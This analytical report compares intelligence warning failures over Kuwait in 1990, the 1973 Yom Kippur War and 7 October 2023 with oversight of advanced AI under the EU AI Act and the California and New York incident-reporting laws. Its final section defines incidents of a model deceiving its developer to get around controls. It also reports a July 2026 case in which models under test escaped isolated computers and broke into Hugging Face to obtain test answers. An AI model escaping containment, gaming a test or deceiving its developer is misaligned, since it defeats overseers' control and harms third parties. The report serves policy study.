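| 25 July | Allen: "warning of war". A DIA analyst tells senators that the signs of an invasion have already appeared | Iraq is unlikely to use military pressure, but could take all of Kuwait in five days |
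| 27 July | Lang and others tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade | Tensions are subsiding |
| 30 July | Lang: Iraq is not bluffing | Some military action is likely if Kuwait refuses Iraq's demands |
| 1 August | | An invasion is imminent |

A busy official who read both columns could easily have picked the more comfortable one, which carried the agency's name and matched what the agencies had been saying for a year. In November 1989 the DIA had judged that Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait over the next three years, and analysts elsewhere widely assumed that Iraq needed years to recover from its long war with Iran. Allen and Lang were asking leaders to drop, within days, a judgment that the intelligence agencies had given them.

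Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did read Lang's message of 30 July. Lang argued that the force on the border was too large for a bluff, so Saddam must intend to use it. According to a summary of Bob Woodward's book *The Commanders*, Powell took this as a personal assessment with no new hard information. Iraq still lacked the communications and munitions for an attack, and had no aircraft in place to support one.

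Powell's reasoning was better than the outcome suggests. A bluff works only if it looks like an invasion, so the size of the force could not show which one was planned. He looked instead for preparations that a bluffer could leave out. The DIA had reported some evidence against his view, noting a supply site near the border on 23 July and supply columns moving south on 27 July. But its analysts did not confirm until 1 August that artillery was moving into attack positions. Powell weighed the warning and rejected it, so this was a failure of receptivity but not, strictly, a case of irrelevance.

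Other officials believed that Saddam would not launch a full invasion. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997), a study by an air force officer who interviewed Allen, collects their explanations. James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen a full invasion. King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt assured Washington as late as 31 July that the threats were bluster, and hardly anyone believed that one Arab state would invade another. Allen told Mitzel that he could not get the president's national security team to stop relying on these personal assessments. The episode closely fits Marrin's theory, because Bush and Baker had their own sources, whom they knew and could telephone, and those sources disagreed with the memorandum.

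Allen's warning had weaknesses too. "A military operation of some sort" covered anything from seizing an oilfield to conquering the country, so a reader could accept the 60 per cent and still think an invasion unlikely. His record was also mixed. In 1973, shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, he had judged in the President's Daily Brief that their military exercises nearby were a bluff. None of this made him wrong in 1990, but it gave sceptics grounds to doubt him.

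Mitzel overstates the evidence in believing that Saddam's speeches alone made the invasion almost certain by 17 July. Mitzel chose the speeches knowing that the invasion had followed, and Saddam threatened the Emirates in the same terms as Kuwait without invading them. Allen said the speeches were not a defining element of his analysis, which rested on images of the troops.

The New York Review of Books reports that on the morning of the invasion, Bush was on his way to give a speech in Colorado, Baker was in Siberia and Powell was leaving for a holiday.

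Greater closeness would probably not have changed this. An official chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department site, records that US intelligence warned the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade, and Lang's messages reached the country's most senior military officer. Britain's government also failed to foresee the invasion, despite the closer working relationship that Lamanna describes. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, later blamed assessment more than collection, and wondered whether "the wish" had become "father to the thought". The British case is evidence that closeness does not prevent a shared mistake, but it is weaker evidence about whether a British analyst who gave Allen's warning, and was closer to policymakers than he was, would have been listened to.

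A conversation between Lang and Powell in mid-July might have helped more than another memorandum. If Powell had said then which signs would convince him, Lang could have directed collection towards them, as Steinberg's advice implies. But some of those signs appeared only a day before the attack. To act on 25 July, Powell would have had to move forces on evidence he thought fitted a bluff equally well.

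### Four letters to a prime minister

In 2023 Israel was deeply divided over the government's plan to limit the power of its courts. Large crowds protested, and some military reservists said they would stop reporting for duty. The government relied mainly on assessments from Aman, the military intelligence directorate. Between March and July, Aman sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters about how Israel's enemies saw these divisions. Yehoshua's *Military intel dispatches reveal PM warned of immediate risk* reported the letters in July 2023, more than two months before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October, so they were not invented in hindsight.

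Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, the head of Aman's research division, wrote letters on 19 March and 16 July. The Jerusalem Post published long extracts, drawing on a report in Haaretz. In March Sa'ar wrote that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas saw Israel's crisis as part of a decline that would end in its collapse, and saw a chance to speed up that decline. He described an opportunity for "a perfect storm" of internal crisis, Palestinian violence and pressure from other fronts. He stressed that this was not just his interpretation, because the enemies' leaders were already taking more risks based on this view. In July he wrote that the worsening crisis made escalation more likely and had put Israel in one of its weakest positions since its founding. Both letters came about a week before an important step in the legislation.

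In May 2024, the army confirmed the four letters in answer to a freedom-of-information request. The prime minister's office replied that none of them warned that Hamas intended to attack from Gaza, and that they contained the opposite. According to its statement, carried by The Jerusalem Post, the March letter described Hamas's strategy as keeping Gaza "on a back burner" while it fought Israel elsewhere. A letter of 31 May stated that "Hamas is not interested in escalation and seeks an agreement with Israel", and recommended steps towards one.

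The published extracts support much of this reply. When Sa'ar wrote in March that Hamas was strongly motivated to attack, he meant attacks from the north, and in July he named Hezbollah as the main threat in the immediate future. JNS's *Netanyahu denies receiving advanced warning of Hamas onslaught* quotes the army as saying that the letters showed how Israel's enemies "viewed the harm to cohesion". This was a strategic warning about rising danger in general, not a forecast of 7 October. Netanyahu could therefore fairly deny that these letters told him of Hamas's plans, but he could not fairly deny having been told that the country was in growing danger.

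Netanyahu doesn't seem to have rejected the judgment itself. On 17 July, the day after Sa'ar's second letter, he said publicly that internal conflict was eroding deterrence and could tempt Israel's enemies. But he blamed the reservists who refused to serve. The judgment supported stopping either the legislation or the protests, and he chose the remedy that left his policy alone. Jervis would have expected this, because a warning is very hard to accept when its obvious remedy is to abandon the government's main domestic project. A prime minister may also suspect that the generals behind the warning are taking sides in domestic politics.

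Sa'ar didn't need better access to deliver his message, because he was writing to the prime minister personally. But shortly before the July vote, Netanyahu refused the army's request that he meet its chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. The meeting would probably have been useful, since Halevi could have answered questions and pressed the point about deterrence. On Gaza, though, he would have had to pass on Aman's view at the time that Hamas didn't want a war. Intelligence analysts and policymakers agreed about Hamas, which was the situation Kent had feared most. Heeding the letters might even have meant sending more troops to the Lebanese border.

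About three hours before the attack, the army sent a note about suspicious Hamas activity to the intelligence officers of six senior leaders, including Netanyahu's. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu’s office admits staff didn’t pass on alert* reports that his office acknowledged he was not told and defended that decision. The officer worked for Netanyahu himself, so distance was not the obstacle. According to JNS's *Netanyahu’s office intelligence officer didn’t pass on alert to him*, the note came with the comment that Hamas was operating as usual and that the army's Southern Command would discuss the matter in the morning. The officer forwarded it to the prime minister's military secretary and did not wake Netanyahu.

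## What went wrong when one agency held the monopoly on assessment in Israel?

Aman, the army directorate that wrote to Netanyahu in 2023, has been Israel's national estimator for nearly all of the country's history, meaning that the government treats its assessment as authoritative. Its officers answer to the army's chief of staff. In October 1973 it was also the only body that analysed intelligence for the government, and it judged that Egypt and Syria would probably not attack. The official inquiry into the surprise attack that followed blamed the monopoly. Israel was surprised at least as badly in October 2023, when no agency had a monopoly on assessments of Gaza.

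### How the army came to judge for the government

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, gave military intelligence the main responsibility for national warning in late 1948, according to Ben-Zur's *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7* (2026). He expected enemies to attempt a quick, decisive blow. Oren's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022) explains that a poor new country could not afford a large standing army, so Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to leave their jobs and reach the front. Frequent false alarms would have been ruinous, and a late alarm could have lost the war. It therefore made sense to put the people who gave the alarm in the same organisation as those who called up the reserves.

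This arrangement put Aman close to the generals and further from the prime minister, which hardly mattered while Ben-Gurion was also the defence minister. In 1963, as he was leaving office, he asked Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, and Zeev Sherf, a veteran official, to review the intelligence agencies. Roll (2025) writes in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that Ben-Gurion wanted future prime ministers to see the full picture even if somebody else ran the defence ministry. Ben-Gurion had also just forced out Isser Harel, who headed both the Mossad (foreign intelligence) and the Shin Bet (internal security). Harel and Aman had disagreed about the danger posed by rockets that German engineers were building in Egypt. Ben-Gurion gave Harel's post to the head of Aman.

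Yadin and Sherf proposed a stronger research department at the Foreign Ministry to counterbalance Aman and write its own assessments of political questions. They also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser to help the government form an independent view. Yadin still meant Aman to be first among equals. Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, carried out little of the plan.

### Two beliefs about Egypt and Syria

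In the 1967 war, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Aman's view of whether Egypt and Syria would fight to regain this territory became known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, defined it as two beliefs. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time.

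Together, these beliefs implied that Egypt would not attack because it did not have the aircraft, and that Syria therefore would not attack either. The forecast for both fronts depended on Egypt's arsenal, not on troop movements. By this reasoning, Egyptian divisions gathering at the Suez Canal had to be exercising, however large the build-up, and Syrian divisions gathering below the Golan had to be expecting an Israeli attack.

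The conception had a respectable origin and had been right before. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) traces it to discussions and documents passed to Israel by Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad spy and the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser. Major General Eli Zeira, who had become head of Aman a year before the war, told the commission that Egypt had held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, quotes him as saying that an officer who sees the same thing a fourth time takes it "as data of a drill".

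But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had changed his plan during 1972 and decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Egypt would seize a strip of Sinai under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles and recover the rest through diplomacy. This plan did not require long-range bombers, but Aman kept checking whether Egypt had met a condition that Sadat had already dropped. After some argument, its analysts also wrongly concluded that Scud missiles, which could have threatened Israeli cities, were not yet available to Egypt's army. Oren writes that the missiles had been in Egypt since early summer.

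### The last days before the war

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, and told her that Syria's army was in position to attack. On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise along the canal, and Marwan warned of war. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in army intelligence, wrote two reports that week arguing that the exercise concealed preparations for an all-out assault. The intelligence officers of the navy and of the army's Northern Command also suspected an attack. They saw less secret intelligence than Aman's research staff, which may have helped them. They judged the ships and guns in front of them without relying on what the best sources had said about Egypt's strategy.

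On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Zeira called this the most serious sign so far but still did not expect an attack.

The next day Aman sent out a review that listed many preparations on both fronts. In its fortieth paragraph, the review concluded that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed, so the probability that it meant to fight was low. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, found that five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Aman's research division thought by then that war was certain or highly likely, but none of the ministers and generals who read the review knew this.

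But Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of Aman's collection department, recalls that Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, who ran research, asked at meetings whether anyone disagreed with Aman's view, and nobody raised a hand. Lapid may have been remembering a different day, and some analysts may have changed their minds late. If both accounts are right, though, most of the specialists expected war and did not say so when asked. Either way, readers received a single agreed judgment with no sign of how many analysts doubted it. By Grabo's standard, a warning counts only once the decision-maker has received it, so the five analysts had not given one.

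That evening in London, Marwan told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that war would begin the next day. At about 04:30 on 6 October, Yom Kippur, Zeira notified the army that the enemy would attack at 18:00. The attack came at about 14:00, before most reservists could reach their units. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Marwan had supplied both the theory and the warning that ended it. (Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, but most intelligence officers reject this, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014).) The Mossad, which ran Marwan, was not responsible for drawing conclusions from his reports. When a judge on the commission asked Zamir whether the Mossad had seriously discussed the possibility of war in the preceding months, he answered that it "was not a forum for assessments".

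### What leaders believed about the listening devices

Israel had hidden battery-powered listening devices on communication lines in Egypt. In the summer of 1972 Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Aman's signals intelligence unit, promised Meir she could count on a timely warning from them. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that the devices became trusted in May 1973, when Israel prepared for war and they correctly indicated that Egypt was only exercising. After that, leaders expected at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack. That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Fearing they would find more, Israel restricted the devices to occasional short tests, and only Zeira could authorise switching them on.

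Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed collection at Aman, testified that from Sunday to Thursday of the week before the war he asked Zeira "twice or three times a day" to activate the special means of collection. Zeira refused. Digli did not expect war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to use everything available.

Zeira's superiors apparently thought the devices were working. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, told the Agranat Commission that he learned only after the war that they had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, said he had been "completely certain" that all of them were on all the time. On the morning of 5 October, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, asked Zeira whether he had noticed anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." The evidence about Meir is less direct, although she had Ben-Porat's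 promise.

Some of this testimony comes from people with a reason to shift the blame. Ben-Porat and Digli each recalled Elazar saying he had asked Zeira whether these sources were in use and Zeira had said yes. Both accounts depend on Elazar's word, and the commission was then deciding whether he should keep his job. Galili had less to gain. Zeira's own testimony supports part of their story. When the commission asked why he had not consulted the chief of staff about leaving the devices off, he replied that it was not in his nature to pass decisions up to his superiors.

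Zeira insists that the devices were on from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis found a telegram that supports him. But Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says this was a technical check that ended at least three hours before Zeira answered Dayan. If Zeira is right, his answer was true, but it described one night's listening, and Dayan could easily have thought it covered the whole week.

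Veterans also disagree about whether listening earlier would have helped. Noam Shapira, a signals intelligence officer on the Egyptian front, thinks the devices would have added nothing to what Aman already had. Kipnis points out that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and passed the order to attack by hand, in paper envelopes. Uri Naaman, then a young officer, recalls that when the devices came on in the last hours, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war.

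Bar-Joseph's article *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) treats the misunderstanding as the missing link between Israel's abundant intelligence and its failure to call up the reserves in time. The leaders took silence from the devices as good news, which was a mistake whatever the devices would have picked up. Silence is only weak evidence of peace when a device is working, and no evidence when it is off. The leaders could not tell whether the devices were on, because the officer who judged war unlikely also controlled the equipment that might have proved him wrong. Zeira told the commission that these sources were his own insurance in case his analysts were mistaken.

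### What the Agranat Commission found

The government set up the inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its interim report of April 1974 gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Aman had clung to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the commission found no grounds for this promise. In the final days before the war, Aman had explained away many warnings as signs of an exercise in Egypt and defensive preparations in Syria.

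The army relied so completely on Zeira's promise that it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts by themselves, a harm that a bad forecast alone would not have caused.

The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Shalev, among others. It cleared Dayan, reasoning that a reasonable defence minister did not have to take precautions beyond those his generals and intelligence chief advised. It praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack.

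It also judged that having a single source of assessment had seriously affected the government's view of the intelligence. Its remedies were much like those of 1963, and the table lists them with the results that Roll describes.

| Recommendation, 1974 | Result |
|---|---|
| An intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the army | Did not take lasting root |
| A stronger Foreign Ministry research unit, responsible for political analysis | Strengthened briefly while Dayan was foreign minister |
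| Aman to concentrate on military questions | Aman remained the national estimator |
| A research unit in the Mossad | Established, and it lasted |

Yadin helped to write both reports, so the later one's resemblance to the 1963 report is weaker support for these remedies than it seems. Oren calls the idea Yadin's "pet project".

Zamir later blamed Aman's resistance and the politics of 1974 for the lack of change. The change would have given the new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, a great deal of authority over intelligence, and two powerful ministers, Shimon Peres and Yigal Allon, did not want him to have it. Rabin did not think the matter was worth a fight. Ben-Zur adds that in 1975 Rabin reaffirmed Aman's responsibility for national warning.

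There were also arguments for leaving Aman in charge. One was that Israel's most urgent threats were military and army officers understood them best. Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, two former Aman officers, argued that moving the work to a civilian body would cost too much. But Roll thinks inertia, Aman's opposition and politicians' lack of interest did more to keep Aman in charge. In 2004, parliament's inquiry into mistaken intelligence on Iraq recommended that the Mossad take over strategic and political assessment. A later committee under Dan Meridor, a former minister, wanted an intelligence staff beside the prime minister and cabinet. The Winograd Commission, which examined the 2006 war in Lebanon, advised Aman to improve its strategic analysis for as long as no other body was ready to replace it.

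### A devil's advocate inside Aman

Shlomo Gazit, who replaced Zeira as head of Aman, created a small review department to argue against the prevailing assessment. It soon became known as the "devil's advocate". Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the head of Aman, so the research chief whose work it criticises cannot easily suppress its criticism. By early 2023 the department was also reviewing how Aman reached its assessments, though specialists still disagreed about how much it improved them.

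Because the unit's job is to disagree, it deals well with one weakness of 1973, the reluctance of junior officers to contradict their superiors. But colleagues expect the devil's advocate to object, so an objection is weak evidence of how worried its author is. Dayan would have learned much more from hearing that five of six specialists expected war. A review department could have helped him only if its papers had gone beyond Aman to the ministers.

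### Did the leaders share the error?

Oren argues that the commission protected politicians at the soldiers' expense. Meir's government limited the commission's remit to the run-up to the war and the first days of fighting, which left out her diplomacy. She had refused to offer Sadat terms he could accept, although he had said repeatedly that he would go to war without them. Her meeting with King Hussein came up in closed testimony, but the public learned of it only 15 years later. Hours before Yadin agreed to serve on the commission, he asked Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister. This was a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that he biased the findings.

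In Oren's view, the important conception was the leaders' belief that the regular army could block any attack, not Aman's conception. About 36 hours before the war, he writes, the leaders set aside Aman's "low probability" estimate and began to act as if war might come. They put the regular army on full alert but did not call up the reserves. Israel had one division in Sinai, and Egypt was about to invade with five. An election was three weeks away, and mobilising seemed worse than waiting. Oren argues that if the leaders had been less sure of their army, they would not have needed the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry to raise Aman's estimate from low to high.

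The Agranat Commission's own findings partly support him. It held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week because of the size of the forces facing Israel, and a large one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. On that view, the army could have prepared properly without a better forecast from Aman.

Kipnis also gives the intelligence estimate relatively little weight. He says that Dayan, with Meir's support, did not expect Sadat to attack before secret diplomacy had been given a chance. Hacohen (2020), in *The Yom Kippur War*, agrees that people have overstated the intelligence failure, but thinks the overstatement protected the army's senior commanders from questions about how badly they had prepared. Both Hacohen and Oren may be right, since blaming Aman suited everyone outside it.

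The events of Saturday morning are harder to reconcile with the revisionist case. Meir ordered full mobilisation as soon as Marwan's warning arrived, despite strong political reasons against it. She might well have done so a day earlier if Aman had told her that most of its specialists expected war. Dayan told the commission that he had "never once heard an estimate that disputed" Zeira's. But Meir could have asked someone other than Zeira to interpret what Hussein had told her. The monopoly made it easy for leaders not to ask, and it gave them a defence afterwards, because the commission could hardly fault Dayan for following the only assessment he had.

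### October 2023: two agencies and one belief

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Aman and the Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza, but former officials and scholars disagree about which of them led. Roll describes Aman as still dominant in strategic analysis generally, though the two agencies may have shared Gaza unequally. Ben-Zur, who worked for both, says the Shin Bet was mainly responsible for warning about Gaza and Aman was secondary. On either account, the prime minister could consult two agencies, and both believed Hamas did not want a war.

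The army's internal review found that Aman had thought Israel's strength deterred Hamas, and that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Major General Aharon Haliva, then head of Aman, had said publicly in late 2022 that he expected five years of calm after the fighting of May 2021. Like the conception of 1973, this belief led analysts to decide beforehand what Hamas's preparations meant. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) describes how young women conscripts who watched the border cameras reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on mock-ups of tanks and border posts. Senior officers decided that these exercises were meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale.

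Almost a year before the attack, Aman had also obtained a detailed Hamas plan, which Israelis codenamed "Jericho Walls". Analysts dismissed it as an aspiration. Jones and Pinfold know of no evidence that it reached the political leadership. Ben-Zur, however, writes that Israel had known of a plan to raid its border communities since 2016, and that Avigdor Lieberman, then defence minister, warned Netanyahu that the results could be worse than those of 1973. Netanyahu rejected Lieberman's proposal for a pre-emptive strike.

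The shared belief led to priorities that made contrary evidence harder to find. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's Southern Command complained that Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, was collecting too little on Gaza, but the gap remained. Roll thinks 2023 was in some respects the deeper failure, because in 1973 Israel at least had a senior dissenter, Zamir, and a superb source, Marwan.

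A second agency may add little if it shares the first one's assumptions. In an invented example, two agencies each miss one attack in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of attacks will get past both. But if a shared assumption makes them miss the same 15 per cent of attacks, and their remaining mistakes are unrelated, just over 15 per cent will get past both, compared with the 20 per cent that one agency would miss alone.

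Defenders of the Agranat remedies can fairly say that Israel never fully tried them. Military intelligence and the Shin Bet divided the work on Gaza more than they competed over it. The Shin Bet specialises in counterterrorism, using arrests, interrogations and informers. Ben-Zur asks why it kept so large a role after Israel left Gaza in 2005 and Hamas built something close to an army. Jones and Pinfold note that Israel has no equivalent of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where agencies have to agree on a collective assessment. Such a committee might have exposed disagreements between the two Israeli agencies, but they had few, and Britain was surprised by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 despite its own committee.

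The agencies failed whether or not they reported directly to the prime minister. The Shin Bet does, while Aman reports to the chief of staff.

Jones and Pinfold look for the cause among political leaders. In their account, Netanyahu wanted Hamas to go on governing Gaza because a divided Palestinian leadership made negotiations over a state impossible. The Prime Minister's Office treated Hamas as contained, and the agencies went along with that view. Bar-Joseph has suggested that senior intelligence officials may have feared for their jobs if they contradicted Netanyahu. Roll likewise says the mistaken assessment came to a considerable extent from political leaders.

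They may well be right about the shared belief, but the public evidence doesn't settle who persuaded whom. The agencies' assessments also supported Netanyahu's policy, and Haliva and Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, had both stated the belief in public as their own. Fear is a weaker explanation, since Aman and the Shin Bet both warned Netanyahu that year about the effects of his most important domestic project. Officials willing to do that could presumably have told him Hamas was preparing for war, if they had thought so.

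### Reform since 2023

Israeli intelligence officers had studied the intelligence failure of 1973 for decades. Milshtein (2026) finds in *50 years and one day* that the old patterns returned anyway, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology.

Most of Aman's changes since the 2023 attack bring it closer to soldiers in the field. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion, sent collection specialists to combat brigades and set up forward intelligence centres among the fighting units. Aman also wants its senior officers to stop dismissing warnings from surveillance soldiers and junior analysts, according to *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026). Officers did dismiss such warnings in 2023, but Aman has made similar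 promises since the 1970s. Jones and Pinfold argue that earlier battlefield reforms, begun after the 2006 war in Lebanon, helped cause the 2023 failure because Aman became very good at finding targets and neglected strategic warning.

In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, presented a change that could matter more. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that the army will base its readiness on what enemies can do instead of on assessments of what they intend. It will prepare to be attacked on several fronts without warning, and has already more than doubled the forces assigned to alert and reserve duty. The regional commands will also have a stronger role in assessing their own areas.

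This policy makes a mistaken estimate less dangerous, whoever makes it. It would have helped in 1973, when Aman had a fair idea of what the Egyptian and Syrian armies could do, but less in 2023, because analysts also underestimated what Hamas could do. The extra forces cost money and keep reservists from their work, a burden Ben-Gurion had hoped good warning would spare the country.

These measures leave open who should be the national estimator. The Shin Bet's own inquiry recommended that the agency concentrate on counterterrorism and leave warnings of war by armies or semi-military forces to the military. This might well prevent confusion over who is responsible, but it would also move the assessment of Gaza back towards the single assessor that the Agranat Commission blamed in 1974. Roll wants a state inquiry to examine who should be the national estimator, but does not call for replacing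 Aman.

Netanyahu long opposed such an inquiry and instead proposed a commission whose members politicians would choose. After the October 2026 election, a bill to create an independent state commission passed its preliminary reading by 65 votes to 50, as The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reported on 25 November. The bill must pass three more readings. The commission would have five members, as the Agranat Commission did, and would have a year to publish an interim report.

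## How far does the comparison hold for AI?

Israel is still arguing about which agency should be its national estimator. For advanced AI, nobody clearly has that job. Government institutes, third-party evaluators and company safety teams all test models. They most want to influence the decision whether to release a model, but the company that built it usually makes that decision.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) takes its lessons from nine arrangements for checking on companies in other industries, not from intelligence. The parallels with intelligence below are this report's inferences from the laws and the earlier cases. The writers on AI cited beside them did not draw these parallels.

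### Who pays, who grants access and who decides

The table is simplified, because practice varies within each row. It includes the EU's scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the officials enforcing the AI Act.

| Warning producer | Who pays | Who grants access | Who receives the warning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Usually the company, by agreement | Ministers and officials, often the company too | The company on release, the government on policy |
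| EU scientific panel | The European Commission, for tasks its AI Office requests | The Commission, which can demand documents from companies | The AI Office | The Commission on enforcement |
| Third-party evaluator | Donors, or the company under contract | The company | The company, and sometimes the public | The company |
| Company safety team | The company | The company | Its executives and board | The same executives and board |

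In most of the intelligence cases, the government paid the analysts, gathered the information and received the warning, and the danger came from another country. An AI company's safety team also warns its employer, but about the employer's own product.

### The EU's qualified alert

*Article 90* of the AI Act lets the panel formally warn the AI Office by sending a "qualified alert". The panel may do this when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and reasons behind it.

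An alert obliges the Commission to consider the matter but not to act. *Recital 163*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90, which is binding unlike the preamble, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or start a measure, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but the regulation doesn't require any when it closes an alert.

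The deadline gives the panel a reader who must respond, which few intelligence analysts have had, so the panel is less likely to be irrelevant. But because an alert requires a majority, a lone dissenter such as Charles Allen, who warned of war over Kuwait in 1990, could not send one. This rule protects companies from rash accusations, but it may also delay a warning until the danger is already widely known.

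Although the panel is called "independent", it is also close to its reader, the AI Office, which helps to run its secretariat. To see a company's documents, the expert leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the office must then agree that the request is necessary. Experts may start an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the office has requested. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so pressure on them is more likely to come from Brussels than from the companies.

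The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026. In October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The experts then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert. So far, the panel's visible influence has come from working alongside the office. The panel's effect may depend on the courts, since lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

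### Incident reports in California and New York

Companies write incident reports themselves, usually after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose reporting rules appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and take effect on 1 January 2027.

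| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
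| Summaries of catastrophic risk from a large company's internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty for large companies | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three require actual harm:

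- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

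An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow these definitions are. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on isolated computers, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that only the fourth definition could apply, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited. The models had perhaps deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company. But it was far from clear that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls the gap a mistake.

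OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, to the public and to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this duty covered the break-in but may not cover future ones.

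The American definition reverses the order in which intelligence officers work. An intelligence officer reports that tanks have moved before anyone decides what the movement means. Under the fourth definition, a company must report an event only if it judges that the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and the company has the most to lose from that judgment. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that governments need reports to find out whether an incident shows increased risk. New York could partly fix this, because its office may add reporting requirements by rule, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

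Outside evaluators can use the same channels, since both laws let any member of the public report an incident. But the receiving office must review companies' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The reporting rules don't give either office the power to hold back a model. Arnold and Llerena fear that information will stay in a state agency with little authority, and they criticise limits on sharing it. California's law provides for sharing incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but not the summaries about internal use, which are closer to strategic warning. New York's office is allowed to share both.

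### When the company grants access and makes the decision

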